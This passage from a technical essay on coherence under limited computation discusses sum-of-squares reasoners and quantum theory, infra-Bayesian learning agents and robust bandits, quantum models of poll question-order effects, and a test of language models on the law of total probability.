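2 − S = (2 − S)²/4.

S equals B(A + C) + D(C − A). One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so S is always 2 or −2. S is therefore at most 2, which restores the classical limit of 3.

The second certificate fails in quantum theory because the operators for incompatible questions need not commute, so some terms of S² no longer cancel. The degree-2 reasoner reaches the same limit as the quantum experimenter because she has not multiplied the answers together, even though, unlike the experimenter, she has joint answers to multiply.

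The match does not extend to every set of questions. A degree-2 reasoner assigns no values to products of three answers, so she cannot represent Pitowsky's three-particle gamble. She can also break the laws of probability for a single compatible pair. If A, B and AB each have the value −1/2, every square of a degree-1 polynomial still has a value of at least 0, but the probability that both answers are "yes" is (1 − 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2)/4 = −1/8. No state on a partial Boolean algebra gives a negative probability. Degree 4 also rules it out, because a ticket that pays 1 if both answers are "yes" and 0 otherwise equals its own square, which must have a value of at least 0.

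### What a stronger bettor can win

A bookmaker with more computing power can exploit a reasoner who treats a pseudo-expectation as a list of fair prices. If the degree-2 reasoner pays 3.41 for tickets on the four statements, the bookmaker only has to list the 16 complete sets of answers to see that she loses at least 0.41. In the Motzkin example, she would pay 31 for the gamble −f and then always lose at least another 26/27. She accepts every positive multiple of a gamble she accepts, so the bookmaker can make the loss as large as he likes.

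Benavoli and colleagues do not call an agent irrational for accepting a negative gamble if she cannot verify that it is negative. This seems fair as a judgment of her reasoning, but her coherence protects her only from bookmakers limited to the same certificates as she is.

She is much safer if she uses the whole range of values that her certificates leave open. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if her judgments are consistent in the full theory, her lower expectation for a gamble is never above the correct one. For instance, a degree-2 reasoner with no prior judgments about the four questions will buy the four tickets for at most 2 − √2 (about 0.59) and sell them for at least about 3.41. These prices are more cautious than the correct limits of 1 and 3, so a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from her.

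This protection depends on her judgments being consistent, and her own test may miss an inconsistency. A degree-2 test would catch the clerk who was certain of all four memos, because her probabilities add up to 4. If she instead gave each memo a probability of 0.85, the total would be 3.4 and the test would find nothing wrong, yet a bookmaker could take at least 0.40 from her.

She can narrow her ranges by raising the degree, but this takes more computation. For 30 yes-or-no questions, the matrix has 31 rows at degree 2 and 466 at degree 4. Certificates of degree 60 always suffice, but then the matrix has more than a billion rows.

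When she learns that the answer to A is "yes", she can update by multiplying every gamble by (1 + A)/2, which is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and then rescaling. This factor adds to the degree of each certificate, so a degree-4 functional is then guaranteed to behave like an expectation only up to degree 2. For unknowns that can take any numerical value, no polynomial is 1 when an event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so Benavoli and colleagues use a weaker rule, which also keeps her lower expectations at or below the correct ones if her judgments are consistent.

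Under this theory, the agent may fail to recognise that a gamble is safe, but she cannot doubt that two descriptions of the same gamble are equivalent, because two sentences with the same truth table give the same polynomial. Peirce's law gives the constant 1, so Pettigrew's student must be certain of it. Similarly, "2^67−1 is prime" contains no unknowns, so it gives the constant 0, and the theory again leaves no room for Mersenne's uncertainty.

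### The weirdness theorem and two ordinary coins

Sums of squares are only one possible kind of certificate. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general result, which they later called the weirdness theorem, for any closed collection of certificates that includes the positive constants. Suppose a reasoner's accepted gambles pass the weaker coherence test. The following statements are then equivalent:

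- She accepts some gamble that always loses, although no certificate reveals this.
- No probability distribution fits all the gambles she accepts.
- Her functionals are not averages of the gambles' values at actual points.
- Any attempt to write her functionals as weighted averages over points requires negative weights.

The theorem is not specific to polynomial time. If she had exponential time and still could not certify some safe gamble, such beliefs would still be possible.

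Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, illustrate this with two coins. Let θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ be the unknown chances of heads–heads, tails–heads, heads–tails and tails–tails, with the left coin first. Gambles are polynomials of degree at most 2 in these chances. A gamble counts as safe if we can write it as a weighted sum of products of two chances, with no negative weights, and we can check this by linear programming.

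The reasoner assigns 1/3 to θ₁² and θ₄², 1/6 to θ₂θ₃, and 0 to every other product. Let l and r be the left and right coins' chances of heads. Then l, r and lr all have the value 1/2. If the left coin lands heads, her probability of heads on the right becomes L(lr)/L(l) = 1. Likewise, tails on the left makes tails on the right certain. Benavoli and colleagues call this entanglement, because no distribution over the four chances gives all these values.

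The conflict appears in the gamble −(l − r)² − l(1 − l), which can never make a gain. She values it at 1/6, so she would pay for it. A reasoner who uses sums of squares would immediately reject her beliefs, because they give the square (l − r)² the value −1/3. A bookmaker can therefore exploit her by using a different certificate, without necessarily having more computing power. The coin certificate also cannot show at any degree that θ₁² − θ₁θ₂ + θ₂² is safe, although this polynomial is a sum of squares.

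The coins also seem less mysterious than entangled particles. The reasoner's probability that they match when tossed together is the value of θ₁ + θ₄, which is 2/3. She becomes certain of a match only because her update multiplies the coins' separate chances, as if the left coin came from one toss of the pair and the right coin from another. An ordinary device could produce these results by fixing two tosses in advance. With probability 1/3 each, both would be heads–heads, both tails–tails, or one heads–tails and the other tails–heads, in random order. No distribution over the chances gives her values, because any such distribution would make the two tosses independent once the chances were known.

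### Quantum theory as bounded rationality

Benavoli and colleagues argue that quantum theory is a theory of this kind. They represent a particle by a unit vector x with complex components. A gamble on one particle is a quadratic expression in these components, with coefficients given by a matrix G. The gamble is safe exactly when G has no negative eigenvalues, which is easy to check. For two particles with vectors x and y, the expression uses the products of their components. Some gambles are then safe even though G has a negative eigenvalue, and recognising all the safe ones is NP-hard.

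If the only gambles a reasoner must accept are those whose G has no negative eigenvalues, her functionals are exactly the operators W in Gleason's theorem, which give the usual quantum probabilities. Some of these functionals are entangled, and for each entangled one she accepts a gamble that loses for every pair of vectors x and y. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that computation is more fundamental than physics, and that the paradoxes of quantum theory come from judging a computationally limited theory by a standard with no computational limits.

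The derivation assumes much of quantum theory at the start, including the complex vectors and the form of the gambles. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that a broader certificate, based on squares of polynomials in the real and imaginary parts of the vector components, takes polynomial time too. They leave open why the narrower one would apply in nature.

Their own example of entanglement makes this problem worse. When the components are real, the gamble is h = −2(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁)², whose payoff is never positive, but an entangled state assigns it the value 1. The broader certificate makes it possible to verify efficiently that the payoff is never positive, even for complex components. Computational difficulty therefore doesn't explain why quantum theory assigns h a positive value.

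"Polynomial time" is also misleading when there are many particles. The time is polynomial in the size of the matrix, but the number of rows doubles with each additional two-level particle. For 50 such particles, the matrix has more than a million billion rows.

The two kinds of reasoner also fare differently when their bets are settled. The degree-2 reasoner loses money once a referee reveals all four answers. In a quantum laboratory, an experimenter measures h on the entangled pair without revealing x and y, and the result is always 1. A classical bookmaker who has proved that h can never yield a gain and sells it for 0.50 therefore loses 0.50 every time.

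## Learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of probabilities

A betting test checks an agent's prices at a single moment, but an agent that acts repeatedly must also learn from what happens. The usual guarantees for learning agents assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, drops this assumption. Each hypothesis describes only part of the agent's environment, and its credal set contains the probability distributions consistent with that description.

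### When no hypothesis is true

Suppose a Bayesian agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin: the probability of heads is always 0.2, or it is always 0.8. The true probability is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the agent eventually becomes almost certain of 0.8. It will then pay 0.75 for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads, and lose an average of 0.15 per toss for as long as it keeps betting.

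Adding hypotheses would solve this case but not the general problem. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that any family of hypotheses with an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent. The problem is worse when the world contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may lie outside the class. If both players use strategies outside the class the other assumes, both assumptions are false.

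One alternative is to assume nothing about the environment and compare the agent with the best policy on a fixed list. The agent's regret is how much less reward it earns than that policy. But regret can grow with the square root of the number of policies, so a guarantee based on it is of little use for a long list.

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the hypotheses but lets them be incomplete. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people may react to its past behaviour in ways it can't predict, so it needs a set of distributions for them. In the coin example, an incomplete hypothesis might be that the probability of heads is at least 0.5 on every toss. This is true, and an agent that relied on it would pay up to 0.50 for the ticket.

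The agent applies Γ-maximin to whole policies, choosing the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. An agent with several hypotheses can also give them prior weights. It then finds the worst case under each hypothesis separately and averages the results using those weights.

### Affine measures and the branch not observed

In the dilation example, an agent with a credal set turned down a good bet after seeing a fair coin land. The bet was a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if a second coin, whose probability of heads p is unknown, lands the same way. If the agent starts with 0.40, its main plans have these values:

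| Plan | Expected final amount | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever the first coin shows | p/2 + (1 − p)/2 | 0.50 |
| Never buy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Buy only after tails | 0.20 + (1 − p)/2 | 0.20 |

The best plan is to buy whatever the result, which guarantees an expected 0.50. But an agent that conditions every distribution on what it sees will keep its 0.40 after either result.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by using affine measures instead of probability distributions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, define an affine measure as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, and λ and b are numbers that are at least 0. If f gives the reward for each history, the affine measure assigns it the value

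λ · E_μ[f] + b,

where E_μ[f] is the expected value of f under μ. An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. A set of affine measures, called an infradistribution, gives f the lowest value that any member gives it.

When the agent observes an event, it updates in three steps:

1. It removes the part of each λμ that lies outside the event, without rescaling the rest.
2. It adds to each b the reward that λμ had assigned to the histories it removed.
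3. It shifts and rescales the whole set, so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1.

The third step treats all members alike, so it never changes which option is best. Because the first step doesn't rescale the measures, each one retains the probability it assigned to the observation.

Suppose the agent planned to buy in both cases and now sees heads. For each p, the remaining measure has weight 1/2, and b is (1 − p)/2, the amount it expected from buying after tails. All the values are linear in p, so we need to check only the two extremes:

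| p | Carried forward from tails | Total if it buys | Total if it keeps 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0 = 0.20 |

The worst case is 0.50 for buying and 0.20 for keeping the money, so the agent buys, as it had planned. The third step doubles both numbers.

These totals are the values that the complete plans "always buy" and "buy only after tails" had before the toss. The update only regroups the terms, so the agent ranks the two plans the same way before and after seeing the coin. It also has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the coin, since it can always choose a plan that ignores the result. With a single distribution, b is the same for every option, and the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described an equivalent rule in 1993, and infra-Bayesianism combines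 it with the theory of learning from repeated rewards.

The rule preserves a good plan but doesn't find one, so the agent has to choose its whole plan at the start. If the agent had intended to keep its money after tails, b would be 0.20 for every p. After heads, buying would then have a worst case of 0.20 and keeping the money 0.40, so the agent would keep its money there too. After an observation, the agent's affine measures also depend on its rewards and on what it would have done in the other branch, so they no longer describe only its beliefs.

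### Robust bandits and their benchmark

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the result of its own choice. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. An adversary first picks the true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. Each round then has three steps:

1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. The adversary chooses any distribution from that arm's credal set, possibly in response to earlier rounds.
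3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The value of an arm is its lowest expected reward under the true hypothesis. If V is the highest such value, the regret after T rounds is

T · V − (expected total reward).

Suppose the true hypothesis is that the average reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. Then V is 0.4, and a learner that averages 0.4 per round has no regret, even if arm 1 would have averaged 0.7. One reason to accept such a lenient standard is that, as Appel and Kosoy note, regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode for some robust problems with many steps per episode.

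Several hypotheses can be true at once, which makes the benchmark more demanding. For example, an arm that always pays 0.6 satisfies both "at least 0.4" and "at least 0.55". If both hypotheses are in the class, a learner with low regret under every true hypothesis must earn about 0.55 or more.

Appel and Kosoy investigate when such learning is possible. They call a problem learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^q for some q below 1, so the average regret per round shrinks towards 0. Their main tool, a decision-estimation coefficient, roughly measures how much reward a learner may miss under hypotheses that it can barely distinguish from its current prediction, with a number ε setting the threshold. The problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε as ε approaches 0, and the learner can predict outcomes well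 enough. It is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

Their predictions come from a betting market, as in logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction is far from the hypothesis's credal set. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which limits how much any of them can win. However, a prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, a hypothesis might guarantee at least 0.7 from an arm that actually pays 0.8, while the market predicts 0.9. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

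For robust linear bandits, where linear equations define the credal sets, they obtain regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors and reduce its dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis space from Z² to Z. For robust reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, their bound is of order √(H²S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before the other factors. These results limit only the amount of experience a learner needs, and the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

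### A fast learner and the limits of speed

Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for one linear case. Arms x lie in one ball and outcomes y in another, possibly of a different dimension, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, and the adversary may choose any expected outcome in the second ball that satisfies them.

For example, let the arm be a number x from −1 to 1 and the outcome a point (y₁, y₂) in the unit disc. The hypothesis is that y₁ = x/2 on average, and the reward is y₂. The adversary then sets y₂ to −√(1 − x²/4). This is −1 when x = 0 and about −0.87 when x is 1 or −1, so the best arms are 1 and −1.

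The learner doesn't know the equations. It uses an ellipsoid to record which combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. Each arm's score is the lowest value, across outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty for outcomes unlike those in the record, so the learner is pessimistic about the adversary. At first it has seen few outcomes, so it underestimates the adversary's freedom and tends to score arms too highly, which makes it optimistic about the hypothesis.

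The learner plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome differs too much from what it had recorded, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, so the learner needs only about log T of them. Each period between enlargements adds regret of order √T, and the remaining errors add about 1/√T per round, so the total regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

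The learner chooses an arm by maximising a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, which an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock can solve to high accuracy in polynomial time. Their first algorithm had regret of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T.

This problem includes ordinary linear bandits, where the average reward is an unknown linear function of the arm. Their worst-case regret is at least of order √T, so no learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

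Small generalisations make fast learning NP-hard. Learning is fast here if the learner runs in polynomial time and its regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the problem size, for some fixed α > 0.

| Change to the linear case | Problem that a fast learner could solve |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex, such as the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, instead of a ball | Split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them |
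| Arms form a shape with flat faces, such as a cube, instead of a ball | The same problem |
| The coefficients of the outcome in the equations may depend on the arm | Decide whether a network has k points that are all linked to each other |

If a randomised learner were fast in any of these cases, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. A fast deterministic learner would imply P = NP.

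The proof for the cube extends the example with the disc. The arm has a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1 for each point i in a network. For each link between points i and j, the equations fix one coordinate of the outcome in proportion to xᵢ − xⱼ. The reward is the one remaining coordinate, so the best arm is again the one that leaves the adversary the least room to lower it. This arm maximises the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links. Some corner of the cube always reaches the maximum. At a corner, each link between a 1 and a −1 contributes 4 and every other link contributes 0, so the best corner splits the points into two groups with as many links between them as possible.

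In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where such an agent can find the best arm easily, but learning is still hard. Each hypothesis guarantees a reward for the links within a hidden group of k points, and the best arm is that group. The adversary shows the same network in every round. If k of its points are all linked, they might be the hidden group, so a learner with low regret has to find such points. These theorems concern the hardest cases, and faster methods may work on typical ones.

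### The first implemented agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian learning agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the extreme points of each set of affine measures, because these are enough to find the worst case. On four ordinary two-armed bandits, the agent with a single affine measure behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

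The second test used the two arms that pay 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, with probabilities that could change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees 0.4. In any round, it can get at most 0.3 less than the better arm would have paid, which happens when arm 1 would have paid 0.7. The comparison agents were Bayesians certain of one corner of the allowed region. One that always chose arm 1 could get 0.5 less than the better arm. This is a weak comparison, since Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

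Another experiment used Newcomb's problem. An open box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor has accuracy α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 90%, it earns $9 on average, compared with $2 for taking both. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested, whereas causal decision theory, which treats the contents of the box as already fixed, always recommends taking both.

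The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and let the prediction depend on the policy. A single probability distribution for each policy would have been enough, so the test provides little evidence about the value of credal sets.

The last test was a bandit problem with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worst case. The Bayesian agents assigned it a prior probability of either 99% or 1%. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for the true world.

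| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm that looked best. Thompson sampling adds exploration by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, but it barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

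In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent thus did as well as a Bayesian agent with a correct prior and avoided the large losses of one with a badly wrong prior. But a Bayesian would not have needed a very accurate prior to do the same. From the figures, always choosing the trapped arm appears to lose about 960, while always avoiding the better arm in a safe world appears to lose about 40. A Bayesian who knew which arm gave higher rewards would therefore avoid it if the probability of a risky world were above 40/1,000, or 4%.

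### Is the worst case too cautious?

The trap experiment supports a common objection to this approach. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of a Bayesian with the correct prior. In the test with intervals, the infra-Bayesian agent would never switch to arm 1, no matter how often that arm gave the higher reward.

An agent's choice can depend on whether it assigns probabilities to its hypotheses or merges them into one credal set. Suppose it gives weight 0.9 to a hypothesis under which two options guarantee 0.5 and 0.4, and weight 0.1 to a hypothesis under which anything might happen, so both options guarantee 0. The weighted totals are 0.45 and 0.36, so the agent prefers the first option, and the second hypothesis doesn't affect the choice. If the agent instead put everything that either hypothesis allows into one credal set, both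 options would guarantee 0 and it would have no reason to prefer either.

Aryal and colleagues combined the safe and risky worlds in the second way. If they had given the safe worlds a weight of 99% and the risky worlds a weight of 1%, their agent would have behaved like the Bayesian with the 1% prior. It would have had the same small regret in mostly safe worlds and the same disaster in risky ones.

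More informative hypotheses also make an agent less cautious. In the interval test, a designer could add the hypothesis that arm 1 yields at least 0.6 in every round. A learner with low regret would then earn about 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and still about 0.4 if it is false. So the objection seems right about agents with only vague hypotheses, but less convincing against the theory as a whole. It does mean designers can't avoid judgments about probability just by choosing the worst case.

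### An incomplete model of the world is not ignorance of logic

Infra-Bayesian agents can act well with an incomplete model of the world, but the framework does not by itself represent ignorance of logical facts. Credal sets require logical omniscience, and the affine measures that replace them after an update respect the same logical relations between events.

In Mersenne's case, a designer could treat the result of Cole's multiplication as an observation, like the toss of a coin, and let its probability range from 0 to 1. Mersenne could then have planned for both answers. But the model would not connect the answer to what he already knew about multiplication, or let an hour of calculation change his beliefs before he saw Cole's result. The agent must also work out the worst case and the best response for each hypothesis, and Kosoy and Pathak prove that this can be NP-hard even when the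 agent knows which hypothesis is true.

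## Tests of probability judgments in people and language models

The theories so far describe how a limited reasoner could assign and revise probabilities. Psychologists and AI researchers have measured the probabilities that people and language models give, so we can check whether their errors fit the pattern that any of these theories predicts. Quantum probability makes the most precise prediction about people's errors.

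### Question order and the quantum model

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half of them heard the Clinton question first. Clinton's share of "yes" answers rose from 50% when his question came first to 57% when it came second, while Gore's fell from 68% to 60%.

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, explain this by treating the two questions as incompatible. They use only the mathematics of quantum theory and don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. A vector of length 1 represents a person's beliefs, and a subspace represents each answer. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the vector's projection onto that answer's subspace. Giving an answer replaces the vector with this projection, rescaled to length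 1, so the first answer changes the beliefs that determine the second.

In their simplest example, each answer is a line in a plane, and the "yes" lines for Clinton and Gore are 45° apart. The starting vector gives a 70% chance of "yes" for Clinton and 96% for Gore when each question comes first. After either answer to the first question, the vector lies at 45° to both answers to the second, so the chance of "yes" is 50% for whichever politician comes second. The gap between the two politicians therefore shrinks, as it did in the poll.

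Wang and Busemeyer expect questions to be incompatible when people rarely consider them together and have to construct an answer on the spot. Someone with long experience of considering two questions together may be able to represent both at once, and then the order of the questions should not matter.

The model also makes a prediction about every pair of questions. However large the order effect is, the probability of answering "yes" to one question and "no" to the other should be the same in both orders. Let P and Q be the projectors for "yes" to questions A and B, and let ψ be the belief vector. If A comes first, "yes, no" has probability |(1 − Q)Pψ|² and "no, yes" has probability |Q(1 − P)ψ|². Since P² = P and Q² = Q, these add up to the inner product of ψ with Mψ, where

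M = P(1 − Q)P + (1 − P)Q(1 − P) = P + Q − PQ − QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves M unchanged, so the total is the same when B comes first. Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". Among people who answered both questions in the Gallup poll, it held almost exactly:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.47% | 2.55% |
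| Yes to Gore only | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| *Different answers, total* | 22.14% | 22.46% |

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 US national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants. In each survey, a random half of participants answered the questions in one order and the rest in the other.

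For each survey, Wang and colleagues calculated how much question order changed the share of respondents answering "yes" to A and "no" to B, and the share answering "no" to A and "yes" to B. The equality requires the two changes to cancel, so the 70 results should lie on a line through the origin with slope −1. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report that the results lie close to this line, with a correlation of −0.82.

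A Gallup poll about two baseball players violated the equality. When the question about Pete Rose came first, 34% of people gave different answers about Rose and Joe Jackson, compared with 19% when the question about Jackson came first. The derivation assumes that only the earlier question changes a person's beliefs, but the interviewers described each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him. This is a reasonable explanation for the violation. The equality has no adjustable parameters, so it could not have been tuned to fit the other surveys.

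### Simpler explanations

Some classical models satisfy the equality, although Wang and Busemeyer argued that classical models do not generally satisfy it. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds to their argument with a class of "repeat-choice" models that satisfy the equality using only ordinary probability.

A simple model in the same spirit shows how this can work. Suppose everyone has a definite opinion on both questions and answers the first one honestly. People whose two opinions differ change their second answer to match the first with probability r. People whose opinions agree change their second answer to contrast with the first with probability s. If a share d of people have differing opinions, the probability of giving different answers is

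(1 − r)d + s(1 − d).

The order of the questions does not appear in this formula, so the equality holds for any r, s and d, but the model still produces order effects. With r = 0.32, s = 0.07, and 52% of people trusting both politicians, 1% only Clinton, 24% only Gore and 23% neither, the model matches all eight percentages in the Gallup poll to within half a percentage point. The model has five adjustable numbers and the poll has only six independent percentages, so the close fit is weak evidence for the model, but it shows that the equality does not require incompatible questions. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) also cites work by Costello and Watts, who attribute order effects to classical probability with some noise.

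The quantum model also has difficulty with repeated questions. Suppose someone who answers "yes" to A and then answers B always says "yes" when asked A again. In the quantum model, this means PQP = QP. Reversing the order of the factors gives PQP = PQ, so PQ = QP, and the order of A and B cannot matter. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* concludes that the standard theory cannot describe questions that people answer consistently in this way and that also show order effects.

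Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, replied with an experiment on 325 participants and 12 sets of issues. They asked about one issue, then another, then the first again, and reported that the results supported the quantum prediction that the repeated answer becomes uncertain. However, the simplest models predict a lot of uncertainty. In the 45° example, half of the people who said they trusted Clinton would say the opposite when asked again after one question about Gore.

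The quantum model also offers an explanation of the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist. They typically judge "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" to be more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". In Busemeyer and Wang's example, projecting the belief vector directly onto "bank teller" gives a probability of 0.02, while projecting it first onto "feminist" and then onto "bank teller" gives 0.09.

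In quantum models of judgment, the conjunction fallacy and order effects both come from incompatible questions. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes experiments by Yearsley and Trueblood that found both effects in judgments about political nominations. But Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, tested the main quantum models by varying question order and rejected their explanation of the fallacy.

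Limited sampling can produce the same fallacy without incompatible questions. In the Bayesian Sampler, a model by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), a person imagines N cases, counts the S cases in which the event occurs, and adjusts the result towards 1/2:

estimate = (S + β)/(N + 2β), with β above 0.

Suppose "bank teller" has a true probability of 0.05 and "feminist and bank teller" has 0.04. With β = 1, someone who imagines 18 cases for "bank teller" and only 8 for the more complicated conjunction will, on average, estimate their probabilities as 0.095 and 0.132. The conjunction gets the higher estimate because it is based on fewer cases.

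### Quantum probability as a saving of effort

In 2020 Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues proposed quantum probability as a foundation for rationality in reasoners with limited resources. They pointed out that Bayesian reasoning quickly becomes intractable and argued that quantum probability gives simpler descriptions that cover more cases.

For thirty yes-or-no questions, a model in a plane needs only 31 numbers, one angle for the belief vector and one for each question, while a joint distribution needs more than a billion. But such a small model imposes strong constraints. If each answer is a single line, the probability of "yes" to Gore after "yes" to Clinton must equal the probability of "yes" to Clinton after "yes" to Gore. In the Gallup poll, these were about 92% and 74%. A larger space avoids this conflict but needs more numbers.

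The surveys also give little evidence that the events in people's minds form a partial Boolean algebra. Two incompatible questions cannot produce a contextual state, because any two probabilities fit some joint distribution. The order effects concern how answering one question changes the probabilities for the next, which a state does not describe. To test the event structure, an experiment would need something like the four questions in a ring. Each question would also need to have the same probability whichever question accompanies it, and order effects violate this condition.

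People's errors fit one quantum prediction well, but the prediction also holds if people have ordinary opinions and change a few of their answers. Neither explanation covers Mersenne's difficulty, which involved a long calculation, because people can say whether they trust Al Gore without one.

### Language models and the law of total probability

Tests of language models can ask for many related probabilities without letting the model see its earlier answers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used this to test seven models on the law of total probability. If exactly one of several conditions z holds, the law requires

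P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z).

One test item concerns a textile plant that may close. The prompt gives the reports and past records of three news sources, and the model has to infer whether a certain newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is P(X) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

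Suppose a model gives the correct values for the parts but answers 0.40 when asked directly for the probability that the plant closes. If the model will buy and sell bets at these values, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on the closure for 0.40. The bookmaker can then buy back the same risk through bets on the newspaper and bets on the closure that are called off if the newspaper turns out to be of the other kind. With suitable stakes, the bookmaker gains about 0.09 whatever happens.

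Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the sum in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some gaps might appear only because a model's answers vary with the wording, so Potash asked some items in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across all three.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
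|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap weights large gaps more heavily and uses fewer items, so it can exceed the average gap. Its estimates are also rough, and for Opus, Grok and GLM the data are consistent with no persistent gap.

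The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Every model did well on simple calculations where the prompt gave all the probabilities. The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts that were described only in words such as "usually". On these claims, Gemini's average gap was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80.

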